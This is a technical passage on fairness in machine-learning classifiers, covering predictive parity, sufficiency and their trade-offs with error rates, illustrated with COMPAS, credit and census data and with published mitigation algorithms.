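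| | Selection rate, group A | PPV, group A | Selection rate, group B | PPV, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 10% | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Classifier 2 | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Coin toss between them | 30% | 63% | 30% | 70% |

Both classifiers satisfy predictive parity, but the mixture has a PPV gap of 7 points. The set of classifiers that satisfy predictive parity is therefore not convex, and many optimization methods need convexity to guarantee that they find the best solution.

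Some standard bias mitigation tools cannot handle predictive parity. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains why exponentiated gradient reduction is one of them. The method constrains averages over groups that can be identified from the data in advance, such as everyone who reoffended, but the group of people whom the classifier labels positive changes with the classifier.

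Adding the PPV gap to the training objective as a penalty is possible but unreliable. Zeng and colleagues point out that the penalty is highly non-convex in the model's parameters, even for simple models. Training can therefore stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

### Fixing the target value first

The constraint becomes linear once the target is a specific number. A PPV of at least two-thirds, for example, means at least two true positives for every false positive, and both counts are linear in the classifier's decisions.

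Celis and colleagues built a meta-algorithm on this idea and solved the problem that Zafar and colleagues had left to future work. The user chooses how close the ratio of the groups' rates must be to 1. The algorithm divides the possible rates into overlapping intervals, finds the most accurate classifier that puts every group's rate inside each interval, and keeps the best result. With a required ratio of 0.8 and steps of 0.01, it searches 80 intervals. The result is provably close to the most accurate fair classifier, but only if the algorithm has a good estimate of how features, groups and outcomes are distributed.

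The experiments show how much the results depend on that estimate. Celis and colleagues divided the lower false discovery rate (1 − PPV) by the higher one, so that 1 means predictive parity. On a German credit dataset of about 1,000 people, their algorithm reached 0.99, compared with about 0.85 for the best alternative. On COMPAS it reached only about 0.80, below the 0.91 that COMPAS's own labels achieve on ProPublica's counts. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which targets error rates, reached 0.98 at its best. Celis and colleagues attribute their algorithm's COMPAS result to the Gaussian distribution they fitted, which matched the data poorly. This may help explain why the Meta Fair Classifier, which implements their method, barely changed either gap in the tests by Majumder and colleagues.

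Jiang and Dobriban fix the target differently. Two PPVs differ by at most 5 points exactly when both lie within 2.5 points of some common value. For each candidate common value, their method solves a linear program for the best TPR and FPR in each group, then compares the results. It searches over a few rates instead of all the model's parameters, so it avoids the local minima where training with a penalty can get stuck. Their COMPAS results don't show how well this works for PPV alone, because they also constrained three other rates.

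### When the best rule skips the highest scores

Baumann and colleagues asked which decision rule is best for a decision maker who must satisfy predictive parity. In one example, a bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 from each default. If 60% of its borrowers repay (a PPV of 0.6), the average loan earns 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = 3, regardless of who the borrowers are. Once the PPV is fixed, the bank's profit therefore depends only on how many loans it makes. As long as the average loan is profitable, the bank maximizes its profit by approving as many people as it can at that PPV.

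Their Theorem 3 describes how to do this in each group:

- **If the target PPV is above the group's base rate,** the bank starts with the highest scores and works down. The average score of those approved falls towards the base rate, and the bank stops when it reaches the target. This is an ordinary threshold.
- **If the target PPV is below the group's base rate,** approving everyone would make the PPV too high. The bank starts with the lowest scores and works up until the average reaches the target. It then refuses everyone with a higher score.

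The proof for a target below the base rate starts from the lowest average score that any selection of n people can have, which is the average of the n lowest scores. This minimum rises with n. Once it equals the target, every larger selection has a higher average, so no rule can approve more people at the target PPV.

Group A in the earlier three-score example has a base rate of 56%. The largest selection with a PPV of 50% includes all 600 people with scores of 0.2 or 0.5, but only 200 of the 400 people with a score of 0.8. Selecting only the 400 people with a score of 0.5 would give the same PPV but select half as many people. Likewise, if the target FOR is above a group's base rate, the optimal rule gives the negative label to the people with the highest scores.

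A bank might choose a target below one group's base rate if that group is small. Baumann and colleagues simulated two populations that differ only in the size of group 1. In both, 39% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 would repay. Without a fairness constraint, the bank would approve everyone with at least a 30% chance of repaying, and the PPVs would be 51% and 63%. Under predictive parity, the most profitable rules are:

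| | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | PPV in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 2 (equal group sizes) | above 0.44 | above 0.08 | 60% |
| Population 3 (group 1 is a tenth the size of group 0) | above 0.37 | below 0.84 | 56% |

In population 2, the bank holds the group with the lower base rate to a much stricter standard. Doing the same in population 3 would mean refusing too many profitable customers in the larger group, so the bank instead lowers the PPV of group 1. It does this by refusing the group's best applicants, about 12% of the group, while lending to people who are almost certain to default.

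Baumann and colleagues call this an extreme form of within-group unfairness. A court that did the same would detain a group's lower-risk defendants and release its highest-risk ones. However, predictive parity does not require such a rule, because the thresholds from population 2 would also equalize the PPVs in population 3. Based on the simulated distributions, those thresholds would cost the bank about 10% of its unconstrained profit, compared with 7% for the optimal rule. A regulator could therefore require ordinary thresholds as well as predictive parity, at a modest extra cost in this example.

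### When ordinary thresholds are enough

Zeng and colleagues give a condition that rules out this problem. It uses each group's PPV at the cutoff that would be best without a fairness constraint. If the lowest of these PPVs is at least as high as the highest group base rate, every optimal classifier under predictive parity uses an ordinary threshold in each group. The condition always holds if no group's base rate exceeds the cutoff.

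The COMPAS model that Baumann and colleagues trained meets the condition at a cutoff of 0.50, because its lowest PPV (65%) is above its highest base rate (49%). Populations 2 and 3 both fail it, with a lowest PPV of 51% and a highest base rate of 60%, but ordinary thresholds are still optimal in population 2. So when the condition fails, the best rule may skip the highest scores, but it doesn't have to. Zeng and colleagues also prove that, under a further technical assumption, ordinary thresholds cannot be optimal if the group with the low PPV makes up a large enough share of the population.

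They turned the result into a post-processing algorithm called FairBayes-DPP, which works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model to estimate each person's probability of the outcome from their features and group.
2. Check the condition on the data. If it fails, consider a different fairness criterion.
3. Try many thresholds for the first group. For each one, find the thresholds that give the other groups the same PPV. This search is quick because PPV rises with the threshold.
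4. Keep the set of thresholds with the lowest cost of errors.

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on COMPAS, comparing white defendants with all others, and on Adult, a census dataset, comparing men with women. Over 100 runs on each dataset, the algorithm had a smaller average PPV gap than an unconstrained model and almost the same accuracy. One-sided paired t-tests gave p-values of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ for COMPAS and 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ for Adult.

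These p-values are strong evidence that the average gap fell, but not that it fell by much or in every run. With 100 runs, they correspond to average reductions of about 0.6 (COMPAS) and 0.35 (Adult) standard deviations of the difference between the two methods. If the differences were roughly normal, FairBayes-DPP had the larger gap in nearly three in ten COMPAS runs and more than a third of Adult runs. The test may also be too favourable, because the training, validation and test sets were random samples of 70%, 50% and 30% of the data, drawn with replacement, so the same person could appear in more than one.

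Results on simulated data are easier to interpret because the true gap is known. When the base rates were 20% and 60%, FairBayes-DPP reduced the average PPV gap from 11.3 points to 3.8 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. When both base rates were 20%, there was no true gap, but the measured gap was still 4.6 points without mitigation and 4.9 points with it, even though each test set had 5,000 people.

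The size of the initial gap also mattered on CelebA, a dataset of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict 26 attributes, such as blond hair or a big nose, and compared the PPVs for men and women. FairBayes-DPP narrowed all 12 gaps that began above 7 points. Of the 14 smaller gaps, it narrowed nine and widened five. Accuracy fell by more than one point for only two attributes.

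### Equal PPV or equal FOR on COMPAS

Baumann and colleagues calculated the best thresholds for their COMPAS model under each constraint. If wrongful detention and wrongful release are equally bad, the results are:

| Constraint | Threshold, white | Threshold, others | PPV, white | PPV, others | FOR, white | FOR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 65% | 68% | 30% | 34% |
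| Equal PPV | 0.52 | 0.49 | 67% | 67% | 30% | 33% |
| Equal FOR | 0.57 | 0.47 | 71% | 66% | 32% | 32% |

Small changes to the thresholds close either gap. Equalizing PPV leaves a FOR gap of 3 points, slightly smaller than before. Equalizing FOR reverses the PPV gap, leaving white defendants' PPV 5 points higher.

Both constraints lower the threshold for defendants who are not white, which means detaining more of them. Without a constraint, this group has the higher PPV and the higher FOR, and lowering its threshold reduces both. Raising the threshold for white defendants increases their PPV and FOR. Applying the base-rate identity to the figures in the table gives a difference in detention rates of roughly 15 points without a constraint, 20 with equal PPVs and 30 with equal FORs. Reweighing moves the thresholds in the opposite direction.

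The side effects can be much larger if wrongful detention is ten times as bad (a shared cutoff of 0.85) or if wrongful release is (0.15):

| Shared cutoff | Constraint | Threshold, white | Threshold, others | PPV, white | PPV, others | FOR, white | FOR, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Equal PPV | 0.84 | 0.85 | 92% | 92% | 38% | 46% |
| 0.85 | Equal FOR | 0.98 | 0.62 | 99% | 76% | 40% | 40% |
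| 0.15 | Equal PPV | 0.27 | 0.05 | 49% | 49% | 18% | 3% |
| 0.15 | Equal FOR | 0.16 | 0.15 | 43% | 50% | 11% | 11% |

At a cutoff of 0.85, equalizing the false omission rate (FOR) means releasing almost every white defendant and creates a gap of 23 points in positive predictive value (PPV). At 0.15, equalizing PPV means detaining nearly every defendant who is not white and widens the FOR gap from almost nothing to 15 points. Baumann and colleagues add that if the non-white group were much smaller, the best rule would release its highest-risk members, as in population 3.

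The same thresholds may not equalize PPV or FOR for new defendants. At a cutoff of 0.50, the unconstrained gaps are 3 points in PPV and 4 in FOR, which is close to the noise floor of a typical COMPAS test set. The thresholds also equalize PPV and FOR only as measured by the labels, which here record arrests. *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, by Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, summarizes later experiments with synthetic data in which post-processing coped with several kinds of bias, but bias in how the outcome was measured was particularly difficult to mitigate.

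### Software that can target PPV or FOR

Few toolkits offer these constraints. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared their own open-source toolkit with AIF360 and Fairlearn, the two most popular alternatives. Most AIF360 methods do not let the user choose the fairness metric. Fairlearn offers more choice, but its main methods are exponentiated gradient reduction and the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Exponentiated gradient reduction cannot express PPV or FOR constraints.

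OxonFair lets the user choose a performance measure to maximize and a fairness measure to limit. It then searches for the best threshold for each group:

1. Sort each group's members by score. Running totals of people with and without the outcome give the numbers of true and false positives and negatives at every threshold.
2. Combine the groups' thresholds in every possible way and calculate both measures for each combination.
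3. Return the combination with the best performance among those that meet the fairness limit, or the one that comes closest to meeting it.

The search only has to calculate each measure, so a ratio such as PPV is no harder to handle than a TPR. Delaney and colleagues list the difference in precision (the PPV gap) among the measures the search can minimize. *BiMi Sheets* describes the toolkit more narrowly, as limited to weighted sums of the four counts, which would exclude PPV and FOR if taken literally.

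The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. In a test with demographic parity, the search took 0.04 seconds for two groups and 43 seconds for five.

OxonFair can choose thresholds on validation data that the model did not see in training. If a model fits its training data perfectly, its PPV on that data is 100% and its FOR is 0% in every group, so there is no gap to correct. Delaney and colleagues showed this problem for TPR gaps with a decision tree trained on Adult. With Fairlearn, there was no gap on the training data but a gap of 8.8 points on the test data. With OxonFair, the gap on the test data was 1.1 points.

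Most of the OxonFair experiments cover demographic parity and equal TPRs, so they don't show how well the toolkit closes a PPV or FOR gap. OxonFair gives the positive label only to people above their group's threshold, so it cannot produce the rule that was optimal in population 3. This limits a bank maximizing profit but protects its best applicants.

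## Can both gaps be closed at once?

Two groups can usually have equal PPVs and equal FORs if their calibrated scores vary enough and the decision rule can use group membership. Unequal base rates don't prevent this, because the groups' selection rates can differ to compensate. However, ordinary thresholds rarely equalize both measures, and the rules that do usually label some people positive while labeling some higher-scoring members of their own group negative.

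### When the score is the obstacle

Canetti and colleagues consider a calibrated score that gives everyone their group's base rate, say 56% in one group and 41% in the other. The PPV is then 56% in the first group and 41% in the second, no matter who gets the positive label. No rule based on the score and group membership can equalize these PPVs. It can only avoid the gap by giving nobody in one group the positive label, which leaves that group's PPV undefined.

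Canetti and colleagues call this example "somewhat contrived". They rule it out by requiring the same score values to occur in both groups. If there are at least two such values, group-specific thresholds can equalize either PPV or FOR, but not always both, even when the base rates are equal.

For example, a score might be almost perfect for one group and close to 0.5 for nearly everyone in another. A threshold gives the first group a high PPV and a low FOR. In the second group, the many people who score near 0.5 lower the PPV if they fall above the threshold and raise the FOR if they fall below it. Canetti and colleagues' proof uses a less extreme example in which both groups have a base rate of 50%, but one has evenly spread scores and the other has scores concentrated around 0.5.

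The base-rate identity implies that these groups can have the same PPV and FOR only if they also have the same selection rate. But when thresholds select an equal share of each group, the selected scores have a higher average in the spread-out group, which therefore has a higher PPV and a lower FOR.

An earlier example had two groups, each with a base rate of 50%. In the first, 40% of people had a score of 0.2, 20% had 0.5 and 40% had 0.8. In the second, the shares were 10%, 80% and 10%. Suppose a rule gives the positive label to the top half of each group, choosing at random among people with a score of 0.5. The first group then has a PPV of 74% and an FOR of 26%, while the second has a PPV of 56% and an FOR of 44%. No rule can make the second group's labels more informative than its scores allow, so sufficiency is possible only if the first group's labels become less informative. The most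 accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency is right 56% of the time in both groups, which lowers the first group's accuracy by 18 points and leaves the second group's unchanged.

### Which pairs of PPV and FOR a group can have

Benger and Ligett worked out exactly which pairs of positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR) are possible with a calibrated score. Their analysis assumes that the score takes a finite number of values, as COMPAS deciles do, and it allows randomized decision rules.

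For a given selection rate, selecting people from the highest score down until that rate is reached gives the highest PPV. If only some of the people with the last score can be selected, the rule chooses among them at random. The same rule also gives the lowest FOR, because the base-rate identity implies that FOR falls as PPV rises at a fixed selection rate.

A rule can easily produce weaker pairs by assigning labels at random, rather than by score, for some share of cases. Each of these cases gets the positive label with probability μ, the group's selection rate. This leaves the selection rate unchanged but moves PPV and FOR towards the base rate. If every label is assigned at random in this way, both equal the base rate.

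On a graph of FOR against PPV, the attainable pairs form a region, and the best pair at each selection rate lies on its boundary. While the rule is working through people with score s, the PPV on the boundary is:

PPV = s + c / μ

Here c is the sum, over all scores above s, of each score's distance from s times the share of the group with that score. While s stays the same, the pair moves along one smooth line or curve. When the rule has selected everyone with score s and moves on to the next score, s and c change, and the boundary has a corner. At the corner, everyone with a score of at least s has the positive label and everyone else has the negative label, which is an ordinary hard threshold. Every other point on the boundary involves a random choice at the cutoff. On the stretch with the highest possible PPV, that choice is among people with the top score and changes only the FOR.

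In the three-score example, group A's two useful thresholds give a PPV of 80% with an FOR of 40%, and a PPV of 65% with an FOR of 20%. Group B's two give a PPV of 80% with an FOR of 31%, and a PPV of 62% with an FOR of 20%. No pair of hard thresholds gives both groups the same PPV and the same FOR.

### Where the groups' regions overlap

Sufficiency requires both groups to have the same PPV and the same FOR, so this pair of values must lie where the groups' regions overlap. Each group's base rate is a weighted average of its PPV and FOR, so it lies between them. The shared PPV must therefore be above the higher base rate, and the shared FOR below the lower one. In the example, the PPV must be above 56% and the FOR below 41%.

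For two groups, it follows from the geometry that an overlap exists if two conditions hold:

- The group with the lower base rate has some scores above the other group's base rate.
- The group with the higher base rate has some scores below the other group's base rate.

Groups A and B meet both conditions. One pair they can share is a PPV of 65% and a FOR of 25%.

Group B needs a selection rate of 40%. The rule gives the positive label to all 200 people with a score of 0.8 and to 200 of the 300 with a score of 0.5, chosen at random. Of these 400 people, 260 (65%) have the outcome. Of the other 600, 150 (25%) have it.

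Group A needs a selection rate of 77.5%, because 0.775 × 65% + 0.225 × 25% = 56%, the group's base rate. The best rule at that rate selects all 400 people with a score of 0.8 and 375 of the 400 with a score of 0.5. Its PPV of 65.5% and FOR of 23.3% are slightly better than group B's 65% and 25%. To match group B, the rule must decide about 5% of group A's cases at random, selecting each with a probability of 77.5%.

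The coin lowers accuracy in group A from 68% to 67.25%. But the two regions' boundaries also cross, at a PPV of 66% and a FOR of 26%, and there neither group needs the coin:

| Rule | PPV, A and B | FOR, A and B | Selection rate, A and B | Accuracy, A and B | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cutoff (0.5 and 0.8 positive) | 65%, 62% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% | 68%, 71% | 17 points |
| First shared pair | 65%, 65% | 25%, 25% | 77.5%, 40% | 67.25%, 71% | 27 points |
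| Pair where the boundaries cross | 66%, 66% | 26%, 26% | 75%, 37.5% | 68%, 71% | 28 points |

At the crossing, labels are random only for people with a score of 0.5. These people are equally likely to have the outcome or not, so either label is right half the time and accuracy doesn't fall. However, the TPR gap grows by 11 points.

If there is no overlap, a rule can still satisfy the formal definition of sufficiency by giving everyone in one group the positive label and everyone in the other the negative label. Each label then occurs in only one group, so there are no predictive values to compare. Benger and Ligett point out that such a rule only predicts which group a person belongs to.

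### Finding the most accurate shared pair

When there is an overlap, the most accurate shared pair lies on its boundary. For a given overall selection rate, a higher PPV means fewer false positives and fewer missed cases, so no rule inside the overlap can be better than the best one on its edge. Benger and Ligett's algorithm searches this edge:

1. Start with a PPV equal to the higher base rate and move upwards.
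2. At each PPV, calculate the lowest FOR that each group can have. The higher of the two is the lowest FOR they can share.
3. Divide the edge wherever either group's boundary has a corner or the two boundaries cross. Within each piece, find the lowest cost of errors by solving a quadratic equation and checking the endpoints.
4. Turn the best pair into a rule for each group. A group on its own boundary gets a threshold, with a random choice at the cutoff if necessary. A group inside its boundary also needs a coin or some other departure from a threshold.

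The algorithm needs only calibrated scores and group membership, so a developer can apply it without retraining the model.

### Results on credit, recidivism and income data

Benger and Ligett compared their most accurate sufficient rule with an ordinary cutoff of one half on three datasets:

| Dataset and groups | PPV before | PPV after | FOR before | FOR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
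|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (white, Black) | 91.0%, 78.5% | 91.2% in both | 19.8%, 12.9% | 23.5% in both | 88.19% | 86.76% |
| COMPAS (white, Black) | 66.1%, 68.1% | 64.5% in both | 32.7%, 36.2% | 33.5% in both | 66.29% | 65.63% |
| ACS Income (men, women) | 79.6%, 76.0% | 77.6%, 77.7% | 17.3%, 14.0% | 15.5%, 15.5% | 81.90% | 81.67% |

Closing both gaps lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The FICO and COMPAS results are exact because Benger and Ligett calculated them from the same score distributions they used to find the rules. Only the income experiment tested the method on new people.

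**FICO.** The positive label again predicts repayment. The rule for Black borrowers is a threshold, so raising their PPV from 78.5% to 91.2% requires a higher cutoff. Fewer Black borrowers therefore get the positive label. The share of rejected borrowers who would have repaid rises from 13% to 23% for Black borrowers and by about 4 points for white borrowers. The rule closes the FOR gap by making the negative label less reliable for both groups.

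For COMPAS, Benger and Ligett again treated the pooled arrest rates as calibrated scores. The ordinary rule labels scores of 6 and above as higher-risk in both groups. The sufficient rule lowers the cutoff to 5 for Black defendants and, for white defendants, uses a randomized rule close to a cutoff of 6. The published figures imply that the share of Black defendants labeled higher-risk rises from about 47% to 58%, while the share of white defendants stays at about 23%.

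Canetti and colleagues found a similar effect when they roughly equalized both predictive values on COMPAS with a method that leaves some cases undecided. Their rule was much stricter for Black defendants than for white ones.

The COMPAS gaps are zero only if the pooled arrest rates are right for both groups. In Flores and colleagues' table, 35% of Black defendants with scores of 1 to 4 had a new arrest, but the sufficient rule uses a rate of 33.5%. It would therefore probably leave a small FOR gap in the actual arrests.

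The ACS Income experiment is the most realistic of the three. Benger and Ligett divided the predictions of their Californian income model into 100 bins for each sex and calibrated each bin using only training data. They then applied the algorithm to a separate test set and repeated the process over 100 random splits. The average PPV gap fell from 3.6 points to 0.5, and the average FOR gap fell from 3.3 points to 0.4. Accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point.

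Both gaps typically stayed below one point even with a tenth of the original calibration data. But a study needs a large test set to confirm gaps this small, because sampling noise alone would produce average gaps of 2 to 3 points on a typical COMPAS test set.

### Unfairness within groups

Baumann and colleagues call a rule fair within a group if everyone in the group who gets the positive label has a higher probability of the outcome than everyone who does not. Any hard threshold meets this definition, but according to their Theorem 4, the best rule under sufficiency violates it in all but one of the groups.

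The proof begins with a shared PPV. Each group has a threshold that selects as many people as possible at that PPV, but these thresholds usually give the groups different FORs. The group with the lower FOR has to raise it without changing its PPV, so it must select fewer people while keeping their average score the same. Raising the threshold would increase the PPV, so the rule must pass over some people with high scores while selecting others with lower scores.

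In the three-score example, group A has to do this to reach a PPV of 65% and a FOR of 25%. If a coin decides 5% of its cases, the expected results are:

| Score | People | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 395 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 372 | 28 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 8 | 192 |

About eight people with a score of 0.2 get the positive label, while five with a score of 0.8 do not. Other rules have the same PPV and FOR but affect different people. One selects everyone with a score of 0.8, about 362 people with a score of 0.5 and 13 with a score of 0.2. This rule leaves out no one with the highest score, but it selects more people with the lowest score ahead of people with a score of 0.5.

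Baumann and colleagues note one exception, where the groups' boundaries cross. At that PPV, the thresholds that equalize PPV also equalize FOR, so both groups can use ordinary thresholds. Groups A and B can both reach their best accuracy at such a crossing, but the most accurate pair of PPV and FOR values they can share often lies elsewhere. In Benger and Ligett's FICO and COMPAS results, Black people face an ordinary threshold, while white people face the more complex rule. If the COMPAS rule were randomized by coin flip, roughly 7% of white defendants' cases would be decided that way, regardless of their scores.

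Which group has to deviate depends on the score distributions and the costs of errors. In all three of Baumann and colleagues' simulated populations, the group with the higher base rate had to deviate. On COMPAS, white defendants have to deviate, even though they have the lower base rate.

### Is it acceptable to decide by chance?

Under a randomized rule, the same person can get a different decision if the rule runs again, a practical drawback that *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) acknowledges. In *Stochastic Fairness Interventions Are Arbitrary*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2025) examined randomized mitigators in standard fairness toolkits and found that the risk of an arbitrary decision can differ between groups. Enforcing sufficiency can also create this difference, since the rule may randomize decisions for only one group.

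Some philosophers think chance can make decisions fairer. Vredenburgh (2025) argues in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* that decision thresholds are sometimes unfair and that lotteries would be fairer. Vredenburgh also responds to the objection that lotteries should only break ties between people with equally strong claims.

That objection matters here because sufficiency can involve two kinds of lottery. Where the boundaries cross, the lottery only breaks ties between people in the same group with the same score. The odds still depend on the group. At a score of 0.5, 88% of people in group A get the positive label, compared with 58% in group B. With the weighted coin, someone with a score of 0.2 can get the positive label while someone with a score of 0.8 does not, which a defence of tie-breaking would not justify.

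### More than two groups

Each additional group makes sufficiency harder to achieve, because all the groups must share one PPV and one FOR. Suppose a third group, C, has 1,000 people, of whom 50 score 0.2, 900 score 0.5 and 50 score 0.8. Its base rate is 50%, between those of groups A and B.

Group A requires a shared PPV above 56%, and group B requires a shared FOR below 41%. For group C to have a PPV of even 56%, at most 250 of its members can get the positive label: the 50 people with a score of 0.8 and 200 of those with a score of 0.5. The remaining 750 people have a FOR of 48%, which is above group B's limit. The three groups therefore cannot all satisfy sufficiency together, although any two of them could.

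Baumann and colleagues add that even when an overlap remains, it generally shrinks as the number of groups grows. The groups' thresholds must then move further from their best values, which increases unfairness within the groups. Benger and Ligett suggest that future methods for more than two groups should aim to minimize the PPV and FOR gaps when they cannot eliminate them.

A developer may also be unable to use group membership. Benger and Ligett (2025) proved that full sufficiency may be impossible when the data do not fully reveal each person's group. Removing race or sex from the data can therefore make it impossible to close both gaps, even if a rule that used them could do so.

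## How close can a classifier come when error rates must also be nearly equal?

Closing both predictive gaps leaves the error rates free to differ. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FOR, the base-rate identity determines each group's selection rate, which in turn determines its TPR:

TPR = PPV / (PPV − FOR) × (1 − FOR / π)

When two groups have equal PPV and equal FOR, the group with the higher base rate has a higher TPR, unless FOR is zero, and a higher FPR, unless PPV is 100%. If Black and white defendants both had COMPAS's overall PPV of 61% and FOR of 31%, their TPRs would be about 80% and 42%, and their FPRs about 53% and 17%. Equalized odds would instead leave gaps of more than 10 points in both PPV and FOR.

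A compromise is to replace exact equality with a tolerance, so that no gap may exceed 5 or 10 percentage points, for example.

### The smallest possible tolerance

The base rates and the classifier's accuracy together limit how small the tolerance can be. Let J be the average TPR minus the average FPR, and K the average PPV minus the average FOR, where each average is the midpoint of the two groups' values. Suppose that none of the four gaps exceeds δ and that the classifier is better than chance. The selection-rate gap is then at most (π₁ − π₂) × J + δ, and the base-rate gap is at most δ plus K times the selection-rate gap. Combining the two gives:

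δ ≥ (π₁ − π₂) × (1 − J × K) / (1 + K)

With a tolerance of zero, J × K must equal 1, which is the earlier condition for perfect prediction. At COMPAS's overall rates, J and K are both about 0.30 and the base-rate gap is 12.1 points, so at least one of the four gaps must be 8.4 points or more. These rates come very close to that limit:

| Quantity | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 66.8% | 58.4% | 8.4 |
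| FPR | 36.5% | 28.1% | 8.4 |
| PPV | 66.0% | 57.4% | 8.5 |
| FOR | 35.6% | 27.3% | 8.3 |

The error-rate gaps are less than half of COMPAS's current gaps, but the PPV gap is more than twice as wide and the FOR gap is about 2 points wider. At this level of accuracy, a tolerance of 10 points is possible but 5 is not. The calculation shows only that the rates are consistent with each other, and a real score may not be able to produce them.

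### The case for small tolerances

Bell, Bynum and colleagues argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice than researchers assume, because practitioners rarely need exact equality. They suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in FPR may be acceptable, depending on the use.

With every rate rounded to a whole percentage point, a solver listed all the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that a given tolerance allowed for each pair of base rates. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 10 points increased the total from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. More combinations were possible when the base rates were near 50% and when PPV was high.

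Bell and colleagues also derive a formula for FPR, FNR and overall accuracy. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the base rates differ by 10, every combination of FPR and FNR is within the tolerance. However, equal accuracy does not make either label equally reliable across groups.

Neither analysis includes FOR, whose gap can stay large when the other gaps are small. If a classifier has COMPAS's overall error rates, but its TPR is 5 points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants and its FPR is 5 points higher, the PPV gap is 6 points. FPR, FNR and PPV then come close to meeting a 5-point tolerance together. But the FOR gap is 15 points, about the same as Jiang and Dobriban measured when they constrained the other criteria on COMPAS.

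### Can a real classifier make those choices?

Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and census data. For each prediction task, they used an optimization program to choose a fixed number of people to label positive. The program maximized PPV, up to a ceiling of 70%, while keeping the group differences in FPR, FNR and PPV within a tolerance. Of 32 combinations of task and group, only three had no solution at any selection rate.

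The three constraints can hold even when people labeled negative have the outcome at very different rates in each group. In the diabetes data, 90% of women and 45% of men have the outcome, and the program found solutions when it selected 5% to 10% of people. A PPV near 70% is below the base rate for women and above the base rate for men, so the FOR must be above 90% for women and below 45% for men. The FOR gap in any such solution is therefore at least 45 points.

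Because the program also knew everyone's true outcome, it could pick exactly as many true and false positives from each group as the constraints required, whether or not any feature distinguished those people from the rest. Bell and colleagues reason that if a suitable set of people exists, a function that selects them also exists, since it could simply list them. Jiang and Dobriban object that this assumes a classifier can label the test data in any way. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a suitable model once they know one exists.

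Given this objection, the 32 tests can prove that a set of constraints is impossible on a dataset, but finding a solution does not mean that a developer could train a classifier to reach it.

### Working from the ROC curve

Jiang and Dobriban instead start from the error rates a trained score can achieve. Each cutoff on the score gives a group one FPR and one TPR. Plotting TPR against FPR for every cutoff produces the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Choosing at random between two cutoffs can achieve any point on the line between their two points on the curve, so the attainable rates fill the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it.

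On the same graph, the odds formulas imply that all classifiers with a given PPV lie on a straight line through the corner where both rates are 0%, and all classifiers with a given FOR lie on a straight line through the corner where both are 100%. The slopes depend on the group's base rate, so two groups with the same PPV and FOR but different base rates are at different points, while equalized odds requires them to be at the same point.

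Fixing a common PPV makes the constraint linear because a range of allowed PPVs, such as 60% to 70%, forms a wedge between two lines. When both PPV and FOR are constrained, the method tries 100 common values for each, or 10,000 pairs. If no pair has a solution, it loosens all the tolerances by the same factor until one does.

The result is a target TPR and FPR for each group. If the target lies on the edge of the group's hull, a cutoff or a random choice between two cutoffs is enough. If it lies inside, the method also replaces or reverses some decisions at random, changing as few as possible.

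### Adding a limit on the FOR gap

Jiang and Dobriban then limited the gaps in TPR, PPV and FOR together. They often found that no classifier could meet a tolerance of 5 points, so they raised it to 10 and left selection rates and FPR unconstrained. These are the average results for the five racial groups in ACSIncome, with each gap again the largest between any two groups:

| Constraint | Accuracy | Selection rate gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap | FOR gap |
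|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 24 | 25 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| TPR only | 79% | 15 | 11 | 6 | 31 | 12 |
| TPR, PPV and FOR | 57% | 48 | 11 | 57 | 11 | 11 |

The method more than halved the TPR and PPV gaps, but accuracy fell by 21 points and the FPR gap grew from 9 to 57 points. Nearly equal PPVs and FORs require very different selection rates, and if TPRs are nearly equal too, much of that difference must come from false positives.

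A better search would not have prevented this loss of accuracy, since choosing the best attainable rates with the test data itself also gave an accuracy of 57%. Even the 10-point tolerance was slightly too strict in about two-thirds of the runs, and the average loosening was about 4%.

With two groups, the same constraints reduce accuracy much less. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68% to 65%, with gaps of 12 points in TPR, 11 in FPR, 11 in PPV and 8 in FOR. These are not far from the 8.4-point limit, given the sampling noise in a test set of this size. However, mitigation widened the PPV gap from 7 points to 11 and the FOR gap from 3 to 8, so the labels became less consistent across groups. For men and women in ACSIncome, the best attainable rates met all three constraints with no loss of accuracy, but the PPV and FOR gaps were already below 10 points before mitigation.

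The number of groups matters partly because the constraints apply to the two groups that differ most. Bell and colleagues prove that dividing people further, for example by both race and sex, never reduces the largest difference in base rates and usually increases it.

### Which criteria can hold exactly

Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, worked out which combinations of criteria two groups with different base rates can satisfy exactly. They considered seven criteria: equal selection rates, TPRs, FPRs, PPVs, FORs, accuracy, and ratios of false negatives to false positives ("treatment equality"). They counted a combination as possible only if it leaves a real range of choices, which excludes solutions such as perfect prediction.

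A classifier can satisfy any two of the criteria at once, but no four. Defrance and De Bie found 12 combinations to which no further criterion can be added, seven of them pairs and five triples.

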